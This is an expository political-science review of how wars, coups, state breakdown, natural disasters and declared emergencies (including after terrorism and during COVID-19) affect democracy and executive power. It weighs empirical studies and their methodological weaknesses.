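A government at war needs money and soldiers, and the people who supply them can ask for something in return. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, until he needed money to fight the Scots in 1640. The Parliament he called that November made him accept a law requiring it to meet at least every three years. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that Parliament's rise in the seventeenth century worked as a commitment to low taxes. The vote plays a similar role in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, except that in England the king was the one who could not make a believable promise.

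Mass armies may have done the same for ordinary men. Britain began conscription in 1916, when about four in ten men still could not vote. In February 1918, with the war still on, Parliament gave the vote to all men over 21 and to most women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after years of drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars triggered extensions of the vote.

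But some wars loosened control without any bargain, because the government lost. The French regime collapsed after its defeat by Prussia in 1870. Germany became a full democracy in 1919, after its armies collapsed on the Western Front. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute Germany's change to the fear of revolution that followed the military collapse. These cases support the theory of revolt more than the theory of wartime bargaining. If bargaining were the cause, we would expect governments to make concessions while they still needed the soldiers, as Britain did.

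Many wars also produced no such bargain. Prussia and Russia conscripted huge armies in the nineteenth century without giving soldiers much say in government. A government that can execute deserters has less need to bargain with its soldiers than a theory of free exchange suggests. French women kept farms and factories running through the First World War, but the Senate refused them the vote in 1922, and they did not get it until 1944. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893, in peacetime.

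Governments can also compensate people for their sacrifices without giving up power. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage show that countries which mobilized mass armies in the First World War raised taxes on the rich far more than countries which did not. They argue that people demanded these taxes as fair compensation for conscription. Soldiers' families gained from the taxes, which also extended the state's authority.

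In 1917, a single Canadian law gave the vote to female relatives of soldiers, who were likely to support conscription, and took it away from many citizens born in enemy countries. War can help extend the vote, but it does so most reliably where the government needs willing cooperation or has just been defeated.

### Splits within the ruling group

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as a single player, which leaves out the internal disputes that often determine its actions. In 1986, the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter argued that transitions from authoritarian rule begin with divisions inside the regime, typically between hard-liners who want to repress the opposition and soft-liners who want to make a deal with it. A crisis makes this disagreement urgent because each side has to decide whether to order troops to fire, and officers have to decide whether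 to obey.

Soft-liners may want reform for selfish reasons. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, cite figures showing that about 2 percent of leaders who lose power by regular means end up in prison or dead within a year, compared with 37 percent of those who lose it by irregular means. A dictator who expects to fall anyway may therefore prefer to lose an election.

This argument is easy to overstate, because almost every government has internal divisions and historians tend to notice them when a government falls. A split can also change who rules without loosening control. In Zimbabwe in 2017, the army tried to force President Robert Mugabe to resign. When he refused, it encouraged people to demonstrate against him, which it would not have allowed before. Mugabe resigned within days, but his party chose his successor and stayed in power.

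### Do coups lead to democracy?

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other people inside the state to remove the head of government. It is an extreme form of split within the elite, and researchers disagree about what usually follows.

Marinov and Goemans (2014) found in *Coups and Democracy* that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, while most later ones have led to competitive elections. They attribute the change to pressure from abroad. After the Cold War, Western governments began to make aid depend on elections, and the countries that relied most on Western aid were the first to hold elections after their coups.

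Thyne and Powell (2016) found in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?* that coups promote democratization, particularly in countries otherwise least likely to democratize. They argue that even a failed coup can have this effect, because the leader learns from it that he must reform to survive.

One objection, raised on Oxford University Press's blog (2016), is that an election is not the same as democracy. A study that counts elections would record Egypt's 2014 presidential election as a success. The army had overthrown the elected president in 2013, and the interim government quickly announced a timetable for a return to democracy. Less than a year later, General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi won 97 percent of the vote in a race that no major opposition party contested, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists discuss the news.

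Derpanopoulos and three co-authors responded to the optimistic studies in 2016 by examining only coups against dictatorships, since a coup that ends a democracy can hardly promote democracy. They found that the share leading to democracy within two years rose from 14 percent in 1950–1989 to 40 percent in 1990–2015. But a new dictatorship remained the most common result, at 56 percent in the first period and 50 percent in the second. Failed coups rarely led to either a democracy or a new dictatorship.

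The dispute is about which years to compare. Derpanopoulos and his co-authors compared each dictatorship with itself, asking whether it was more likely to end shortly after a coup than at other times. They found that coups clearly raised the chance of a new dictatorship, but the effect on democratization was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The political scientist Michael Miller objected that this method ignores dictatorships that lasted only a year or two after a coup, because they have no coup-free years for comparison. The link between coups and democracy after 1989 reappears if we compare each country with itself instead.

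Derpanopoulos and his co-authors had already reported this second result in an appendix. They pointed out that the difference depends on four short-lived dictatorships that gave way to democracy, in Haiti, Guinea-Bissau, Egypt and Niger. Four cases are very few to base a general claim on, and Egypt's army overthrew its new democracy about a year later.

They also counted civilians killed by governments or their supporters in the year before and the year after 49 coup attempts since 1990. Deaths fell after only one attempt, although in many cases there had been none the year before.

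Many coups change less than either side's argument might suggest. Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015), a researcher's blog post, sorts regimes into broad categories by Polity score and finds that 41 percent of 227 successful coups left the regime in the same category, the most common outcome.

Dahl and Gleditsch offer a way to reconcile these findings. In their data, coups make moves toward both democracy and autocracy more likely, and the direction depends on whether large numbers of people are protesting. When they are, a coup tends to lead toward democracy, and the protests have almost twice the effect they would have without a coup. When nobody is protesting, a successful coup tends to lead toward autocracy. Coup leaders are usually insecure, since fewer than half last two years. A leader facing crowds in the streets can gain their support through reform. Without crowds,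 the main threat comes from other officers, whom he is more likely to purge or bribe.

In Portugal, for example, the officers who overthrew the dictatorship in April 1974 wanted to end the wars in the country's African colonies, and democracy was not their original goal. Some were close to the Communist Party, and many people feared a new dictatorship. Huge crowds celebrated the coup, and in 1975 mass rallies against the communists strengthened the moderate officers, who then allowed electoral democracy.

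However, people may be more likely to protest when they can already see that the regime is weak, in which case the weakness would explain both the protests and the reforms. The optimistic findings also rest on data from before the recent coups in West Africa. The officers who took power in Mali in 2020 promised elections, but in 2025 the authorities gave their leader a renewable five-year term without an election.

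### When the state breaks down

In revolts, wartime bargains and coups, someone usually takes over a state that still works. But sometimes the state itself fails, as Albania's nearly did in 1997.

At the start of that year, several fraudulent investment schemes collapsed. About two-thirds of Albanians had put money into them, and at their peak they owed investors the equivalent of almost half the country's annual output, according to the economist Christopher Jarvis in *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (2000). Protests turned into an armed revolt, and on March 2 parliament declared a state of emergency. The government imposed a curfew and censored the press.

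The executive now had more legal power than it had held in years, but soldiers and police officers deserted, crowds took hundreds of thousands of weapons from army depots, and the government lost control of the south. About 2,000 people died in the violence. In the southern city of Vlorë, people could ignore the censors in the capital, but armed gangs fought over the streets, and it was dangerous to go out at night. The state's capacity collapsed, and civil liberties shrank twice, first because of the emergency rules and then because nobody could protect people from the gangs.

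Acemoglu and Robinson's models do not include this outcome. In them, a revolt destroys part of the country's wealth, and the majority takes the rest and then lives in peace. Albania's rebels had no organization that could take over. President Sali Berisha stayed in office and agreed to form a unity government with the opposition. In April, an Italian-led force of several thousand troops arrived to protect aid deliveries. Albanians voted Berisha's party out that summer, once there was enough order to hold an election.

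## What do storms, droughts and floods show?

Governments cause many of their own crises, which makes it hard to tell what a crisis does to a government. A corrupt regime may wreck the economy and then fall, and the corruption could explain both. But no government can cause a drought or a hurricane, so researchers can use bad weather as a natural experiment, comparing the same country in years with and without it.

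This reasoning works for the weather itself, but less well for the damage. *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025) finds that democracy, good institutions and peace all predict fewer deaths in floods from 2000 to 2018. A study that measured storms by their death tolls would therefore partly measure how well countries were governed.

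Even a simple count of disasters has this problem. Most counts come from EM-DAT, an international database that includes an event if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads the authorities to declare a state of emergency or ask for foreign help. Declaring an emergency and asking for help are political decisions.

### Gains after droughts and other disasters

*Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) studied rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004. Many people there live off farming, so a dry year lowers incomes, usually for a short time. This made the region a good place to test Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that a temporary recession leaves people with less to lose by revolting and forces autocrats to give up power.

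The study compared each country's rainfall with its own average and long-term trend, and removed the effects of anything that affected the whole region in a given year, such as the end of the Cold War. Among countries that were not yet democracies, 10 percent less rain lowered income per person by about 0.95 percent and raised the chance of becoming a democracy the next year by 1.25 percentage points. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that a temporary 1 percent fall in income raised that chance by about 1.3 points, which is more than a third of the average chance of 3.6 percent a year.

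The division is valid only if rain affects politics through income alone. But droughts could also affect politics by sending young men from villages to cities, where it is easier to organize against the government. Brückner and Ciccone therefore looked separately at countries with small farming sectors. Rainfall had no clear effect on income or democracy there, as we would expect if income is the link. The main effect became stronger when they dropped the years of state collapse, which can distort Polity scores.

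Still, 3.6 percent of 700 observations is only about 25 transitions. The result also depends on how one measures rain. A dataset based only on rain gauges shows no clear link between rainfall and income in these years, perhaps because the average number of gauges per country fell from 40 in the 1960s to 8 after 2000. When Brückner and Ciccone used the change in rainfall from the previous year instead of its level, the effect on democracy was positive, negative or absent, depending on the democracy measure. They reply that the theory is about years that are drier than people expect future years to be, not drier than the year before. That is reasonable, but I would trust the result more if it did not depend on this choice.

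In the theory, a recession can also encourage a coup against a democracy. Brückner and Ciccone found no significant effect of rainfall on coups in democracies or on changes from democracy to autocracy. Their estimate suggests that such changes are less likely after dry years. But they had only 255 observations of democracies, with about 14 changes to autocracy, so the estimate is too imprecise to show that droughts are harmless to democracies.

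*Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) is broader, covering disasters of all kinds in 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. It also measures parts of democracy separately, using V-Dem's 0-to-1 indices. In years with at least one disaster, freedom of expression was higher by about 0.021 and civil society participation by about 0.019. The clean elections score was only 0.012 higher, which is hard to distinguish from no change. The gains shrank over time and were gone after three or four years.

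They call this possibility "accidental democratization", because a government may lose some control without choosing to reform. A disaster gives journalists a story that is hard to suppress, and volunteers often organize before officials arrive. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico, for example, reporters exposed incompetence and corruption, and the ruling party had to recognize opposition groups. In 1970, a cyclone killed between 250,000 and 500,000 people in East Pakistan. Anger at the central government's neglect helped a regional party in that year's election, and East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh after a war.

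But volunteer efforts can also lead governments to tighten control. Turkey's government accepted volunteers' help after the 1999 earthquake, then criticized them and imposed stricter controls. In Guatemala, community groups formed after the 1976 earthquake and later joined with political movements, and the state responded with violence.

Rydén and colleagues' averages are weaker evidence of cause than the rainfall study. A freer press probably reports more disasters, so some events may enter the database because a country has become freer. They controlled for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes in each year, but this would not fully solve the problem if reporting improved in a particular country as it liberalized.

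They also found that states of emergency declared for natural disasters were associated with an electoral democracy score about 0.22 higher, while those declared for armed conflict or mass protest were associated with lower scores. The 0.22 difference is about 17 times the one they found for disasters themselves. A more plausible explanation than the declarations raising the score that much is that countries tended to use formal disaster emergencies in their more democratic periods.

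### Losses after storms

Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, found the opposite for island states. They chose islands because a hurricane can hit most of a small island country at once, while even Hurricane Katrina left most of the United States untouched. Their data cover 1950 to 2020 and exclude very small islands, Australia and Indonesia. Some islands, such as Haiti and Fiji, had frequent storms, while others, such as Iceland and Singapore, had none.

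In the year after a storm, a country's Polity score was about 0.7 points lower than it would otherwise have been, or 3.4 percent of the 20-point scale. With a second measure of storms, based on their number, wind speed, air pressure and path over land, the drop was 4.25 percent. Storms had no significant effect in coastal or landlocked countries. As expected, a country's score was not linked to storms that hit ten years later.

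The effect lasted six or seven years, long enough to shape a presidency. It would become the permanent increase in control that a ratchet produces only if new storms kept arriving before the old effects faded.

The islands' average Polity score was 4.7 both in years with storms and in years without them. The fall appears only when we compare each country with its own average and trend. This is the right comparison, since storms hit some islands far more often than others, but the result then depends on estimating the trends correctly.

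Rahman and colleagues explain the fall as a bargain in which people accept less freedom in exchange for relief. In their model, the government first chooses whether to provide relief and whether to rule democratically or autocratically. Citizens see these choices and then decide whether to revolt. Without relief, they have good reason to revolt, and an autocratic government can put down a revolt more easily because it has prepared its army for one. The government anticipates this, so it provides relief and takes more power, and citizens don't revolt.

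The paper's main example is Rafael Trujillo's rise in the Dominican Republic. Trujillo had been president for three and a half weeks when Hurricane San Zenón hit Santo Domingo in September 1930 and killed about 2,000 people. He imposed martial law, which lasted until 1934. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and let him raise money, distribute supplies and do whatever else the situation required. Even a critical biographer, Germán Ornes, credited him with quick and sweeping measures to help the victims.

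Trujillo also used the disaster to have political prisoners tortured and killed. He forced poor people whose homes had been destroyed to move far outside the city, and burned thousands of bodies in its center, supposedly to protect public health. By 1934, he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground with fear, bribery and public jobs. He ruled the country until his assassination in 1961.

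The hurricane gave Trujillo more executive discretion and a reason to limit civil liberties, but it probably didn't create his ambitions. He already controlled the army, and his supporters had terrorized the opposition before the election that brought him to power. He might have become a dictator without a hurricane, and a single case isn't enough to determine how much difference it made.

The wider evidence for a bargain is suggestive. Foreign disaster aid to the islands rose in storm years, while ordinary development aid did not. More disaster aid was associated with weaker political rights, while more development aid was associated with stronger ones. Storms did not make coups more likely or change when elections took place, so coups and election timing are less plausible explanations.

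However, the data do not show which citizens received relief or whether they kept quiet because of it. Worse storms may bring both more aid and more disorder, so aid and repression could be linked without one causing the other. Rahman and colleagues also found that storms reduced political rights only when they used the EM-DAT count, not when they used the physical measures. They suggest the reason is that the physical data include too many small storms. But a government already tightening control may also be quicker to declare an emergency, which puts the storm in EM-DAT.

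### Opposite effects within the same disaster

A flood may push a country toward both democracy and autocracy, in which case we learn little from the average effect. *Can extreme rainfall trigger democratic change?* examines this possibility in 130 countries from 1979 to 2009. It counts a month's rainfall as extreme when it is above the 90th percentile for that place, so an unusually wet month in a desert counts too.

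The simple estimates show no significant link between extreme rain and democracy, or between floods and corruption. The paper then jointly estimates the effects of rain on floods, of floods on corruption, and of both floods and corruption on democracy. If a flood affects 1% of people, corruption rises by 0.175 points on a six-point scale, because officials steal relief money. The extra corruption raises the Polity score by 0.86 points, as angry citizens demand reform. But the flood also lowers the score by 0.65 points in other ways, which the paper attributes to repression. The net effect is a gain of 0.21 points, or about 1% of the scale.

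The paper's game is almost the reverse of the one for storms. The government first decides whether to prevent the theft of relief, voters decide whether to keep it in office, and if it survives, it chooses between democracy and autocracy. Being both corrupt and autocratic would risk a damaging revolt, so the government loses least by leaving the corruption alone and offering more democracy. Both games are coherent, so we can't predict from theory whether a disaster will move a country toward democracy or autocracy until we know what the players stand to lose from each choice.

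I doubt the net figure because the method separates the two effects by assuming that neighboring countries' income affects a country's democracy only through corruption. But rich neighbors can also press for democracy directly, as the European Union has done with countries that want to join. The negative effect is also only weakly significant, and it disappears when the model leaves out national trends and worldwide changes.

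Repression after disasters also varies too much for an average to be useful. Pfaff (2019), in *Assessing the risk of pre-existing grievances in non-democracies*, studied up to 871 sudden disasters in up to 112 non-democracies between 1976 and 2013. Disasters made an increase in repression more likely where people had already been protesting or where economic inequality had been rising, but not on their own.

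The reasoning is that a disaster uses up money the government would otherwise use to buy support. If the government protects the elite first, people who already felt excluded have more reason to protest. Repression may then be cheaper than winning them back. Pfaff also summarizes earlier research linking repression after disasters to constitutions that make emergency powers easy to use.

This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Reed Wood and Thorin Wright found that repression rises after disasters, while Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt found that respect for basic human rights was already declining before them, and did not claim that disasters caused the decline. Pfaff's result also leaves the cause uncertain. Protests, unlike the weather, don't happen at random, and a government facing them might have repressed them even without a disaster. She also measures a disaster's size by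 the number of people affected, which depends partly on how well the government prepared.

### Why do the results differ?

The table shows four estimates as percentages of the democracy score's full range. The shocks differ in size, so the directions of the effects are easier to compare than their magnitudes.

| Study | Shock | Change in democracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Brückner and Ciccone | 10 percent less rain | +0.7 percent |
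| Rydén and colleagues | At least one disaster in a year | +1.3 percent |
| *Can extreme rainfall trigger democratic change?* | Flood affecting 1 percent of people | +1 percent |
| Rahman and colleagues | At least one storm in a year | −3.4 percent |

The difference may be due to where countries started. Almost three quarters of the observations in the African study were of non-democracies, which had plenty of room to improve. The average island had a Polity score of 4.7, which counts as democratic, so it had more to lose. *Democracy in the Aftermath of Natural Disasters* provides some direct evidence that the starting point matters, finding gains only among countries between full autocracy and full democracy. But it is still a guess that starting points explain the gap between Africa and the islands. To test this, researchers would have to compare how the same kind of shock affects countries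 with different starting regimes.

Studies have also tested the role of prior unrest directly, and it seems to make both repression and democratic gains more likely. Pfaff found more repression after disasters in countries with earlier protests, while *Democracy in the Aftermath of Natural Disasters* reports democratic gains in countries that were already unstable and received humanitarian aid. These findings are compatible because an insecure government has to choose between concessions and force, while a secure one can often ignore a disaster's victims.

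The evidence on aid is harder to reconcile. Aid was associated with weaker political rights on the islands but with democratic gains in unstable countries. According to Pfaff's summary, Wood and Wright found that disaster aid reduced repression in democracies but not in autocracies. One speculative explanation is that the effect depends on whether the government controls the money or has to share it with aid agencies and local groups. Donors also don't choose recipients at random, so even the basic correlations may be misleading.

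Another guess is that the kind of emergency matters. A drought lowers incomes over a season and gives the government little reason to impose a curfew. After a hurricane, people need food and shelter immediately, and soldiers may be the only people who can deliver them. Once there, those soldiers can also break up demonstrations. This idea would be fairly easy to test by comparing droughts and storms in the same countries at the same democracy score.

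Part of the idea has some support. Across all countries, Rahman and colleagues found that Polity scores fell more when storms left a larger share of people homeless, while the shares killed or otherwise affected made no clear difference. People without shelter depend heavily on whoever provides it, although the number left homeless also reflects how well the country's houses were built.

Differences in the democracy measure can't explain why the drought and storm studies found opposite effects, because both use Polity. Brückner and Ciccone also got similar results with a separate index of political rights. But the measure may explain part of the difference between the storm study's results and those of Rydén and colleagues. After a hurricane, newspapers might criticize the government more freely while the president rules by decree. V-Dem's score for expression would then rise, while Polity's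 score for constraints on the executive would fall. Neither score would measure whether the state could still enforce the decrees when roads were flooded and soldiers were busy clearing rubble.

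## Do declared emergencies weaken democracy?

A storm can change a country's politics even if the government doesn't declare an emergency, and some governments declare one when very little has happened. To isolate the effect of the declaration, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) compared democracies under a state of emergency with democracies in normal times. Democracy was much more likely to decline in those under an emergency. But leaders often declare emergencies where democracy is already in trouble, so the declaration could be a symptom of the decline as well as a cause.

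### Sixty democracies since 1974

The study covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and measures decline with V-Dem's expert ratings. The ratings show 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down (Lührmann and Rooney, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019). Some democracies collapsed suddenly, for example in a coup, but in most cases elected leaders gradually removed the limits on their own power. The study combines these cases with two sources on declared emergencies and accounts for economic development, inequality and other factors that can affect democracies.

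Researchers usually count a decline in democracy as substantial if V-Dem's electoral democracy index falls by more than 10 percent. *The would-be autocrats' toolkit* (van Lit and van Ham, 2025) uses this threshold and includes both sudden drops and gradual declines over several years. The threshold excludes small declines, but it can also leave out a country whose government has seriously damaged the rights of a few people.

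Lührmann and Rooney first found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. They raised the figure to 75 percent in the second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), which *Comparative Politics* had accepted for publication. Both editions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the increase probably comes from changes in the coding or the statistical model. The later figure is preferable, but the 16-point difference suggests that neither is very precise.

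These figures are relative, which can make the risks seem larger than they are. Suppose a democracy in normal times has a 4 percent chance of starting a substantial decline in any given year (an invented number). A 59 percent increase makes that about 6.4 percent, and a 75 percent increase makes it 7 percent. Under the higher estimate, 93 of every 100 democracies would still get through a year of emergency without starting to decline. But the extra risk adds up if the emergency continues. Over five years, the chance of a decline would be about 18 percent at the normal rate and 30 percent at the higher one.

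Good Authority's article also reports that where a state of emergency coincided with a significant decline in democracy, 86 percent of the democracies eventually collapsed. This figure excludes democracies that declared an emergency without declining significantly. It also rests on at most a few dozen cases, and it would be more informative if we knew how many of the declines without an emergency also ended in collapse.

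Lührmann and Rooney give a plausible explanation of why emergencies would harm democracy. Most rulers now want to look democratic, since openly seizing power could provoke an uprising or foreign intervention. An emergency gives them a constitutional way to gain new powers and a good argument for needing them. The damage may also outlast the leader who declared the emergency, because an opposition party that wins the next election has less reason to give up the powers while it is still trying to establish itself.

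### Symptom or cause?

Turkey is their main example. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency and began to rule by decree. His government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting the coup, fired more than 140,000 people and shut down 1,500 civil society groups. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, Turks narrowly approved constitutional amendments that gave the president much more power.

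However, Turkish democracy had been declining for years by then. In March 2016, four months before the coup attempt, a court put the country's best-selling newspaper, *Zaman*, under trustees, who quickly made it pro-government. Erdoğan would probably have kept weakening his opponents without an emergency, though it is hard to believe he could have fired 140,000 people so quickly.

Countries that declare emergencies differ from those that don't in ways that also affect whether democracy declines. This selection problem can be large enough to produce the whole link between emergencies and democratic decline. In the invented example below, a democracy has an 8 percent chance of declining in a troubled year and a 3 percent chance in a calm one, whether or not its government declares an emergency. But governments declare emergencies in half of the troubled years and in only a few of the calm ones.

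| | Troubled years | Calm years | Expected declines | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 100 | 50 | 8 + 1.5 = 9.5 | 6.3 percent |
| No emergency | 100 | 750 | 8 + 22.5 = 30.5 | 3.6 percent |

A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that emergencies make decline about 76 percent more likely, although in this example they have no effect. Anyone who could tell the troubled years from the calm ones would see the mistake. Real researchers have to rely on substitutes such as income and inequality, which capture some of the trouble but miss much of what matters, such as a prime minister's private decision to get rid of the constitutional court.

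Lührmann and Rooney are aware of this. In the first edition, they compare a state of emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and can also make the patient worse. In the second, they drop the comparison and call the evidence strong, but still claim only that emergencies "might inspire" a decline. That wording seems about right, because the adjustments for development and inequality make some of the simpler alternative explanations less likely but can't separate the effect of a declaration from the intentions of the person who signs it.

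The cause and the outcome also overlap somewhat. V-Dem's electoral index includes freedom of expression and freedom of association, which are among the first things a government restricts in an emergency. If a president bans rallies and closes newspapers for a year, the index falls because of those measures, even if he later lifts them all. To find out whether emergencies do lasting damage, we would need to compare scores from before the declaration with scores from several years after the emergency ended.

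Selection could also hide some of the harm or benefit of emergencies. A government that uses emergency powers to stop an armed takeover may save a democracy. Such cases would make emergencies look less dangerous on average than they are when leaders misuse them.

Leaders who want to weaken democracy have plenty of methods besides declaring an emergency. Van Lit and van Ham identified 53 episodes since 1990 in which an elected government weakened its own democracy, and collected more than 400 different actions from case studies of 44 of them. Many were legal, such as filling courts and electoral commissions with loyalists. In 2011, for example, Hungary's governing party used its two-thirds majority to pass a new constitution and a new electoral law without needing a state of emergency.

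van Lit and van Ham therefore treat crises as conditions that make a decline easier, not as its immediate cause. In their example, changing oil prices in the 1990s did not destroy Venezuelan democracy, but Hugo Chávez exploited the economic situation to carry out policies that did. If they are right, a leader who can't declare an emergency may simply use another method, and the effect of emergency powers is the difference between what he achieves with them and what he would have achieved anyway. This difference could still be large, because an emergency lets him do in weeks what would otherwise take years of appointments and legislation.

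Case studies support the idea that declared emergencies speed the erosion of democracy. Dagan and Benvenisty (2026), in *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, examined South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey and found a clear link between the two, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of their report. Five well-known cases can show how leaders use emergency powers to weaken democracy, but not how often they do so. A country where the president declared an emergency to deal with a flood and then ended it would be unlikely to be included.

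### Disasters and political unrest

The effect of a declared emergency on democracy seems to depend on what prompted it. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz examined emergencies in consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018. He found a link between democratic decline and emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events, but no link between decline and natural disasters. Rydén and colleagues, whose broader sample includes autocracies, found a similar difference between disasters and conflict or protest, but no clear effect from emergencies declared over terrorist attacks.

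One explanation is that the powers affect different people. After an earthquake, a government mostly needs to clear roads and move supplies, and the people it evacuates are not its rivals. In an emergency declared over mass protests, the people under curfew may be the opposition.

The other explanation is, again, selection. Governments whose constitutions make it easy to declare an emergency do so more often after natural disasters, but not during political turmoil. Political emergencies therefore seem to depend mainly on how bad the political situation is. This means that the emergencies most closely linked to democratic decline are also the ones where it is hardest to separate the effect of the declaration from the effect of the turmoil.

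Peltz also found that abuse is less likely where the high court is independent, where opposition parties can investigate the government, and where emergency provisions are designed in certain ways. These findings have the same weakness. An independent court can strike down an abusive decree, but its independence is also a sign that the country has not had a leader determined to take over the courts. Peltz limited his sample to consolidated democracies, which removes some of the difference between healthy and unhealthy countries. Even so, giving a court the same legal powers in a weaker democracy might not have the same effect.

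Not everyone agrees that disaster emergencies are harmless. *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, an article from IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports that natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, about the same increase as when populists take power. It emphasizes repeated disasters and countries with low state capacity, and mainly blames emergency measures that are hard to reverse and accustom governments to limiting freedoms.

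This may not contradict Peltz. A rich, well-established democracy that floods once a decade has the money to help its citizens and can then end the emergency. A poorer country may face another storm before it has repaired the damage from the last one, and its government has less to offer angry people. The island states that lost democracy after storms also fit this explanation. A direct test would be better, but it would have to separate the effect of the emergency measures from the effect of the disasters that led to them.

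### Rights during notified emergencies

Even if a democracy survives an emergency, people may suffer during it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on these rights, lets governments temporarily suspend some of their obligations in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A government that does this, which is called derogation, must notify the other members through the UN Secretary-General. It may restrict movement and assembly, for example, but the treaty never allows torture, slavery or arbitrary killing.

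In *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?*, Neumayer (2013) used this distinction to test whether the treaty works. If it does, governments should restrict only the rights they are allowed to suspend, and torture and killings should not increase. For the period from 1981 to 2008, he compared countries' records during notified emergencies with their records at other times.

The results depended on the type of regime. Autocracies committed more violations of both kinds of rights during emergencies. Countries between autocracy and democracy violated some rights of each kind more often. Democracies showed no statistically significant change. Neumayer concludes that the treaty fails to protect people in the countries where they need it most.

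The treaty may not explain all of the increase in torture. A dictatorship that notifies the UN of an emergency may be fighting a civil war, in which case torture would probably have increased under any treaty. Governments also choose whether to notify the UN. In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss argue that governments derogate to reassure courts, voters and interest groups at home that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A dictator with nobody to reassure has less reason to notify the UN, so notified emergencies are unrepresentative of emergencies in general.

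Some people in democracies did lose rights, even though there was no significant change overall. In December 2001, Britain derogated from its human rights obligations so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. It held fewer than twenty people, some for more than three years, until its highest court ruled against the policy and Parliament replaced it in 2005. So few detentions would barely change a national score for political imprisonment.

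Neumayer's finding for democracies is compatible with the 75 percent figure. If nearly all democracies behave much as before during an emergency and a few decline seriously, the average level of violations will hardly change, but the number of serious declines can rise by a large proportion.

### Emergencies after terrorism

Terrorism is a harder case than a flood because terrorists want to stay hidden. The government may have good reasons to search homes quickly and in secret, but it can use the same powers against political opponents. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) asked whether emergency constitutions affect the number of terrorist attacks and what happens to basic human rights. According to the summary in their 2021 paper, *Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world*, the content of these constitutions affected both terrorism and the government's response in typical Western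 democracies. Governments also frequently abused the provisions to increase repression. Bjørnskov and Voigt considered it an open question how far these results applied to autocracies.

France shows what such abuse can look like in a stable democracy. After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency, which parliament extended six times. Police searched more than 4,000 homes without a judge's warrant. Two weeks after the attacks, the government used its new powers to put 24 climate activists under house arrest while Paris hosted a UN climate conference. The activists had nothing to do with terrorism, but officials said the police were too busy to deal with violent protests.

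France's state of emergency ended in November 2017, when a new law made weaker versions of several of its powers permanent. For example, the police now needed a judge's approval before searching a home. French democracy did not decline by anywhere near 10 percent, so France would not count as a case of decline. But the state had broader powers than it had two years earlier, and the executive probably had a little more discretion.

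This could explain why Rydén and colleagues found no clear effect of terrorism emergencies on democracy while Bjørnskov and Voigt found frequent abuse. Repression of a minority, often an unpopular one, can increase without much change in how a country holds elections. Emergencies are also hard to classify because governments decide what to call terrorism. Erdoğan's government described the alleged coup plotters as a terrorist organization, and Turkey's emergency could reasonably be classified under terrorism, a coup attempt or political repression.

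### The COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic is the largest test so far, because nearly every government faced the same threat within a few months. At least 125 national governments declared an emergency on health grounds, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. The pandemic also removes part of the selection problem, because the virus reached countries whether or not their governments were hostile to the courts. But governments still chose whether to declare an emergency, what powers to take and how long to keep them.

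Many people expected emergency measures during the Covid-19 pandemic to weaken democracy. *Pandemic Backsliding*, an early policy brief by Lührmann and other V-Dem researchers, rated 48 countries as being at high risk of democratic decline. Its first example was Hungary, where parliament had passed a law letting Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely from March 30, 2020. The law also allowed prison sentences of up to five years for some reporting about the virus.

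V-Dem then tracked how governments behaved in 144 countries. It did not count a lockdown as a violation merely because it was strict. Its researchers looked for seven things:

- measures that discriminated against particular groups;
- restrictions on rights that governments may never suspend;
- abusive enforcement, such as police violence;
- emergency measures with no time limit;
- limits on the legislature's role;
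- official disinformation about the virus;
- restrictions on the media.

Some of the abuses were deadly. In Kenya, police enforced curfews so brutally that people reportedly died (Calcea 2021, *How democracy could become one of the pandemic's lasting victims*). *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that police in Angola killed at least seven people, most of them children, while enforcing lockdowns.

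Autocracies behaved worse than democracies overall. V-Dem's 2021 democracy report counted major violations in 9 democracies and moderate ones in another 23, compared with major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies. There were slightly more democracies than autocracies at the time, so the difference in rates was larger than these totals suggest. About two thirds of all countries restricted the media in some way and a third had emergency measures without a time limit, and both groups included many democracies.

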